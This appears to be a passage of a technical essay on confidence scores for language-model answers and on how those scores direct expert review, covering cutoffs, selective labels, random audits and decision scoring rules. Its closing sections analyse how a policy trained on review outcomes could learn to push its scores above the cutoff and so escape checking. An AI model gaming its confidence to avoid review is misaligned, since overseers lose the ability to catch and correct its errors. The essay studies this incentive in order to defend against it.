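Stating confidence as a number adds no parameters, but it takes extra computation. With its analysis, the RLCR policy generated 249 tokens per answer on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the policy trained for correctness alone. Without the analysis, it generated 113, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The classifier generates no text, but it has to process the whole prompt again, including eight paragraphs of evidence. It can process all the tokens in parallel, so it may add less delay than a long analysis while needing more memory.

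Training a finished policy to state its confidence is harder than adding a head or a classifier. After training a HotpotQA policy for correctness, Damani and colleagues trained only its analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. Wang and colleagues used a similar two-stage method in maths and got an AUROC of 0.811, so the outcome seems to depend on the policy and the task.

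A separate classifier could be smaller if the policy's output includes an analysis of its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on solutions with and without RLCR's analysis, after removing the stated confidence. The analysis helped the two smaller classifiers but made little difference to the largest, which could apparently detect the same signs of error from the solution alone.

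### How independent a separate network is

Like ConfidNet's copied encoder or PPO's separate value network, a separate classifier can train without changing the policy. Further training of the policy also can't change the score the classifier gives a particular text.

A classifier with its own parameters can still share the policy's errors. Damani and colleagues' classifiers started from the same pretrained weights as the policy, so they probably began with much the same factual errors and gaps in knowledge. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the policy trained for correctness named the wrong person with 100% confidence. A classifier built from the same base model might learn that answers about obscure awards are often wrong, but it has no better information about who won.

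Training on the same data also limits independence. The probe and the classifiers learned from the same policy's answers in a single domain, and all of them ranked answers poorly in other domains. If further training leads the policy to make new kinds of mistakes, the classifier's old labels won't cover them.

Starting the classifier from a different, stronger model should make it more independent, and in Xiao and colleagues' experiments such a model was clearly better at assessing finished answers. But Damani and colleagues didn't try a classifier from another model family. Their results show that a full-sized copy can beat a linear probe in the training domain, but not how much of its advantage comes from size, fine-tuning or having its own trunk.

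## Using the score to decide which answers an expert checks

Even good scores from a confidence head can waste an expert's time if people use them badly. In a hypothetical example, a policy gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and an expert has time to review 100 answers. The head gives each answer one of three scores.

| Score | Answers | Wrong answers | Score if all log-odds rise by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
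| 0.20 | 100 | 80 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 70 | 0.99 |

The original scores are calibrated. The expert could review every answer that scores below 0.5, or the 100 answers with the lowest scores. For now these are the same answers, and the expert would find 80 errors by reviewing them, compared with about 20 by reviewing 100 answers at random.

### A cutoff fails when the scores shift

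If further training of the policy raises every answer's log-odds by 2, no score is below 0.5, so the cutoff flags no answers and the expert misses all 200 errors. The ranking rule still selects the same 100 answers, and the expert finds 80 errors among them. The cutoff also does worse if the log-odds instead fall by 2. The scores become 0.03, 0.29 and 0.55, the cutoff flags 300 answers, and an expert who has time to check only a random third of them finds about 43 errors.

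Ranking has weaknesses too. It sends 100 answers to the expert whether the batch contains 10 errors or 500. It also needs a batch to rank, so a system that must act on each answer immediately has to use a cutoff, though it can keep resetting that cutoff to the tenth percentile of recent scores. The order of the scores can't be used to estimate how many errors remain, and their values can be misleading. After the upward shift, the estimate from the scores of the 900 unreviewed answers is 19 errors, but there are 120.

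Neither rule finds any of the 70 errors at 0.90. The ranking rule would miss all of them even if the expert had time for 300 reviews.

### A cutoff in a working web agent

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, built a system that acts on a cutoff, although it hands uncertain cases to a model instead of an expert. Their web agent is a vision-language model that reads a goal and a screenshot, then writes an action such as clicking on box 12. They froze this generator and added heads that read five of its layers before it writes anything. The heads choose the type of action, the box and, where needed, a text from a list. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives a confidence score. If it reaches the cutoff, the agent carries out the heads' action, and otherwise the generator writes its own. (The heads can also choose the action and leave only the text to the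 generator.)

With a cutoff of 0.9, the heads decided 12% to 64% of the steps on seven offline test sets, and step success ranged from 0.3 points below to 1.4 points above that of the generator alone. A cutoff of 0.5 raised step success on websites absent from the training data, by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.8 for the 8-billion one, but lowered it by 1.0 to 1.9 points on the four test sets from another collection, GUIAct. Gan and colleagues conclude that the cutoff should stay at 0.8 or above on GUIAct. A cutoff tuned on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, even if the network hasn't been trained any further.

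On WebArena, where agents complete whole tasks on live sites, the lower cutoff raised the success rate from 12.5% to 13.8% for the smaller model and from 13.6% to 14.6% for the larger one. It also cut the number of generated tokens by more than half. The reduction in tokens is a stronger result than the gains in success, which amount to about two of the 174 test tasks for each model and came entirely from tasks that resembled training examples.

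Freezing the generator protected its performance. When the team trained the heads and the generator together, the heads improved by 0.3 to 1.9 points on the offline sets, but the generator's step success fell by 0.5 to 4.9 points. Even with the frozen design, the team had to retrain the heads after fine-tuning the generator for WebArena.

An expert couldn't simply replace the generator in this system, because on the unfamiliar websites the smaller model's heads left 63% of steps undecided at a cutoff of 0.5, which is too many to review. But the generator got only 29% of those steps right, so the score identified steps where help would be valuable.

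### Errors that the policy is confident about

In the invented example, the low scores catch 40% of the errors. The trained agent in *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) does no better. It is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about whole books by searching them and taking notes. It states its confidence in words, such as "low" or "very high", and the reward includes a Brier term for that confidence. If the confidence is too low, the agent returns to an earlier note and tries again.

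Early in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to give its wrong answers low confidence. Late in training, it did so for only about 30–40% of them. Its confidence still matched correctness better overall, mainly because it had become confident in more of its right answers. The policy may not have become worse at recognising any particular error. If training mostly fixes the errors a policy is unsure about, those that remain will tend to be ones it is confident in.

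The agent retried 18.9% of the questions, which used 43% of its tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, to 67.8%. Before reinforcement learning, retries had added 12.5 points. An expert checking the same flagged answers might raise accuracy much more. If about a third of first answers are wrong and the policy flags 30–40% of those, correcting the flagged errors would add 10 to 13 points. About 20 wrong answers in every 100 would still go unreviewed.

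Zhang and colleagues used the confidence the model stated rather than a confidence head's score, so a head on the same policy might catch more of the errors. But their result shows that including a Brier term in the reward does not guarantee that most errors will get low confidence.

### Comparing the score with a step counter

A score is worth comparing with simpler predictors before using it to direct an expert's time. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, at each step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The attempts took place in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). For comparison, a simple regression predicted success from the step number and the agent's output length. The table gives AUROCs for recorded attempts.

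| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of both | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The regression beat trained confidence in two environments and came close in the third. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure. The last row shows that training also taught the agent something the regression couldn't supply.

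A step counter doesn't help an expert decide early whether to intervene, since its AUROC over the first three steps in ALFWorld was 0.50, no better than chance. On the same steps, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.689 before training and between 0.737 and 0.790 after training on live attempts, depending on which of four versions of the reward was used. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after.

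These gains came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training brought no detectable improvement, although it brought some early in TextWorld. The score could therefore help an expert choose which tasks to take over, but not which of several attempts at a task to trust.

### No labels for unchecked answers

If the expert in the invented example reviews only the 100 answers scored 0.20, every new label comes from that group. Suppose the policy then changes, and the number of errors among answers scored 0.90 doubles from 70 to 140. The expert still finds 80 errors in 100 reviews, so the labels used to refit the head contain no evidence of the change.

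Economists and computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that blocks low-scored candidates. If a candidate's score is wrongly low, nobody sees the outcome, so the score never gets corrected. With expert review, wrongly high scores go uncorrected because the expert doesn't check those answers.

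Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors give the definitive test only to patients with a positive first test, the first test appears to miss fewer cases than it does. Similarly, because all 80 known errors had low scores, the head would seem to catch 100% of errors when it actually catches 40%.

### What a random sample can show

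The remedy is to review some high-scored answers at random. If the expert reviews 80 randomly chosen answers at 0.20 and 20 randomly chosen from the other 900, they will find on average 64 errors among the 80 and between two and three among the 20. That is about 67 errors instead of 80.

In return, it gives an estimate of the error rate among the 900. The true rate is 120/900, or 13.3%. With $n$ random reviews and an error rate $e$, the standard error is approximately

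$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}},$$

which is 7.6 percentage points for $n = 20$. One batch is therefore enough to notice a disaster but not much else. Ten similar batches would provide 200 random reviews and reduce the standard error to 2.4 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 18%. Pooling them makes sense only if the policy stays the same in the meantime.

An estimate of the total number of errors has to weight each review by the number of answers it represents. Each of the 80 reviews drawn from 100 answers represents 100/80 = 1.25 answers, and each of the 20 drawn from 900 represents 900/20 = 45. If the expert finds 64 errors among the 80 and 3 among the 20, the estimate is $64 \times 1.25 + 3 \times 45 = 215$. One more error among the 20 would raise it to 260. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that weighting by the inverse of the chance of review makes estimates very noisy when that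 chance is small.

The same weights can go into the loss when refitting the head. They help a linear head, which can't fit every region of $h$ equally well and would otherwise mostly fit the low-scored answers. A sufficiently flexible head wouldn't need them in principle, since the chance of review depends only on a score that the head computes from $h$. Weighting can't help with a group that has no labels.

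Few labelled errors also make it hard to measure how well the head ranks answers. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study and corrected its AUROC for verification bias. In a single simulated data set, the corrected value ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, depending on how many missed cases turned up (0 to 4). In the example, the expert's estimate would likewise depend on how many errors turned up in the twenty random reviews.

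### Finding errors or measuring accuracy

The best plan for finding errors is a poor one for estimating the policy's accuracy. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide answers into groups by confidence and review a random sample from each. If group $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of all answers and has accuracy $\theta_j$ in its sample, the estimated overall accuracy is $\sum_j \pi_j \theta_j$. Its variance is

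$$\sum_j \pi_j^2 S_j^2\left(\frac{1}{n_j} - \frac{1}{N_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of reviews, $N_j$ the number of answers, and $S_j^2$ the variance of correctness within the group. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because they serve only to form the groups. The table applies the formula to the invented example.

| Use of 100 reviews | Errors found, on average | Standard error of estimated accuracy |
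|---|---|---|
| The 100 lowest scores | 80 | no estimate |
| 80 at the lowest score, 20 from the rest | 67 | 6.8 points |
| All 100 at random | 20 | 3.8 points |
| 10, 20 and 70 from the three groups, in proportion to size | 20 | 3.2 points |

Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested such plans on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice exam questions, using the model's own stated confidence. With 200 reviews, the estimate's typical error was 2.46 points when larger groups got proportionally more reviews. It was 4.56 points when every group got the same number, because that put many reviews into tiny groups. Choosing answers purely at random would have given a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the confidence scores helped only a little.

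Another language model could take over some of the checking, but its own errors need correcting. Suppose the judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. If it accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the policy's accuracy is

$$\frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}.$$

Estimating $s$ and $\alpha$ takes human labels, and a small gap between them magnifies every uncertainty. A judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate on a policy that is 80% accurate, but its verdicts don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, only 6 of 56 pairs of policy and judge needed fewer human labels than direct random review, even counting the judge's work as free, and on a harder set with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate at judging GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as doing without it.

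### When review lowers the reward

So far the policy has had no stake in who gets reviewed. That changes if the results of review feed back into its training. Suppose an unreviewed answer earns a reward of 1, because everyone assumes it is right, while a reviewed answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and $r$ of being reviewed, the expected reward is

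$$1 - r(1-p).$$

An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.2 if the expert always reviews it. Improving that chance to 50% raises the average to 0.5. A score above the cutoff lets the answer skip review and raises the reward to 1, even if the answer is no better. An answer that is certainly right gains nothing from skipping review, so the incentive to skip it is strongest for the answers that most need checking.

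Training the head with a proper scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive, because the rule applies only to the head. The policy has a different objective and controls the text that the head reads. A stop-gradient doesn't help either, because reinforcement learning still favours texts that aren't sent for review. If none of these texts are reviewed, the head never gets the labels that would correct it.

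The incentive is absent if a program checks every training answer, as in most of the reinforcement learning described so far. It is also possible to remove it by making the penalty for a discovered error $1/r$ instead of 1. The expected reward becomes

$$1 - r(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{r} = p,$$

which no longer depends on the chance of review. But in the plan with 20 random reviews, an error among the high-scored answers would cost 45, and such a rare and large penalty would make training very noisy. If $r$ is zero for some answers, no penalty is large enough.

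### Why every action needs some probability

The same condition follows from the more general theory of *decision scoring rules*. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) consider experts who forecast the results of several possible actions. A decision maker then takes one action and sees only its result. Ordinary proper scoring rules can fail here because a forecast influences which result the decision maker sees.

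In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to make a forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The expert is paid for improving on the market's forecast for the option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert is paid nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a payment of 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

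Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that with a single expert, no deterministic way of choosing the action makes honesty the expert's uniquely best strategy. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market with many experts, the decision maker must give every action a probability above zero, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about an action that is never taken. Any rule that meets this requirement works if the decision maker divides a proper score by the probability of the action taken. With a single expert, the requirement has rare exceptions. The probabilities can be tiny, but the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse.

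They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions only if the assistant might grade any of them and divides the grade by the probability of choosing that question.

For a confidence head, the actions are to review an answer or to accept it unchecked. The condition becomes simpler because only a review shows whether the answer was right. Every answer needs some chance of review, and that chance can be 100%.

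The theory also assumes that the expert maximises its average score and doesn't care which action the decision maker takes. A head with a stop-gradient fits both assumptions, since training minimises its average loss and that loss includes no penalty for being reviewed. Ordinary training also gives the head no way to manipulate the choice, because it computes the loss on labels that people have already collected. For the head alone, random review is therefore useful for getting missing labels but isn't needed to make the head report accurately.

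The policy fits the theory much less well, because it may lose reward when the expert reviews an answer and because it also writes the answer whose correctness is in question. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses the first problem by compensating forecasters for decisions that go against their interests. If review lowers the reward for even a correct answer by 0.1, say because of the delay, adding 0.1 to the reward of every reviewed answer would cancel that loss. This works only if the designers know how much reward the policy loses through review. None of the studies in this section trained a policy whose reward depended on being reviewed, so it is unknown how quickly a policy would learn to avoid review or how much random checking would be needed to prevent that.
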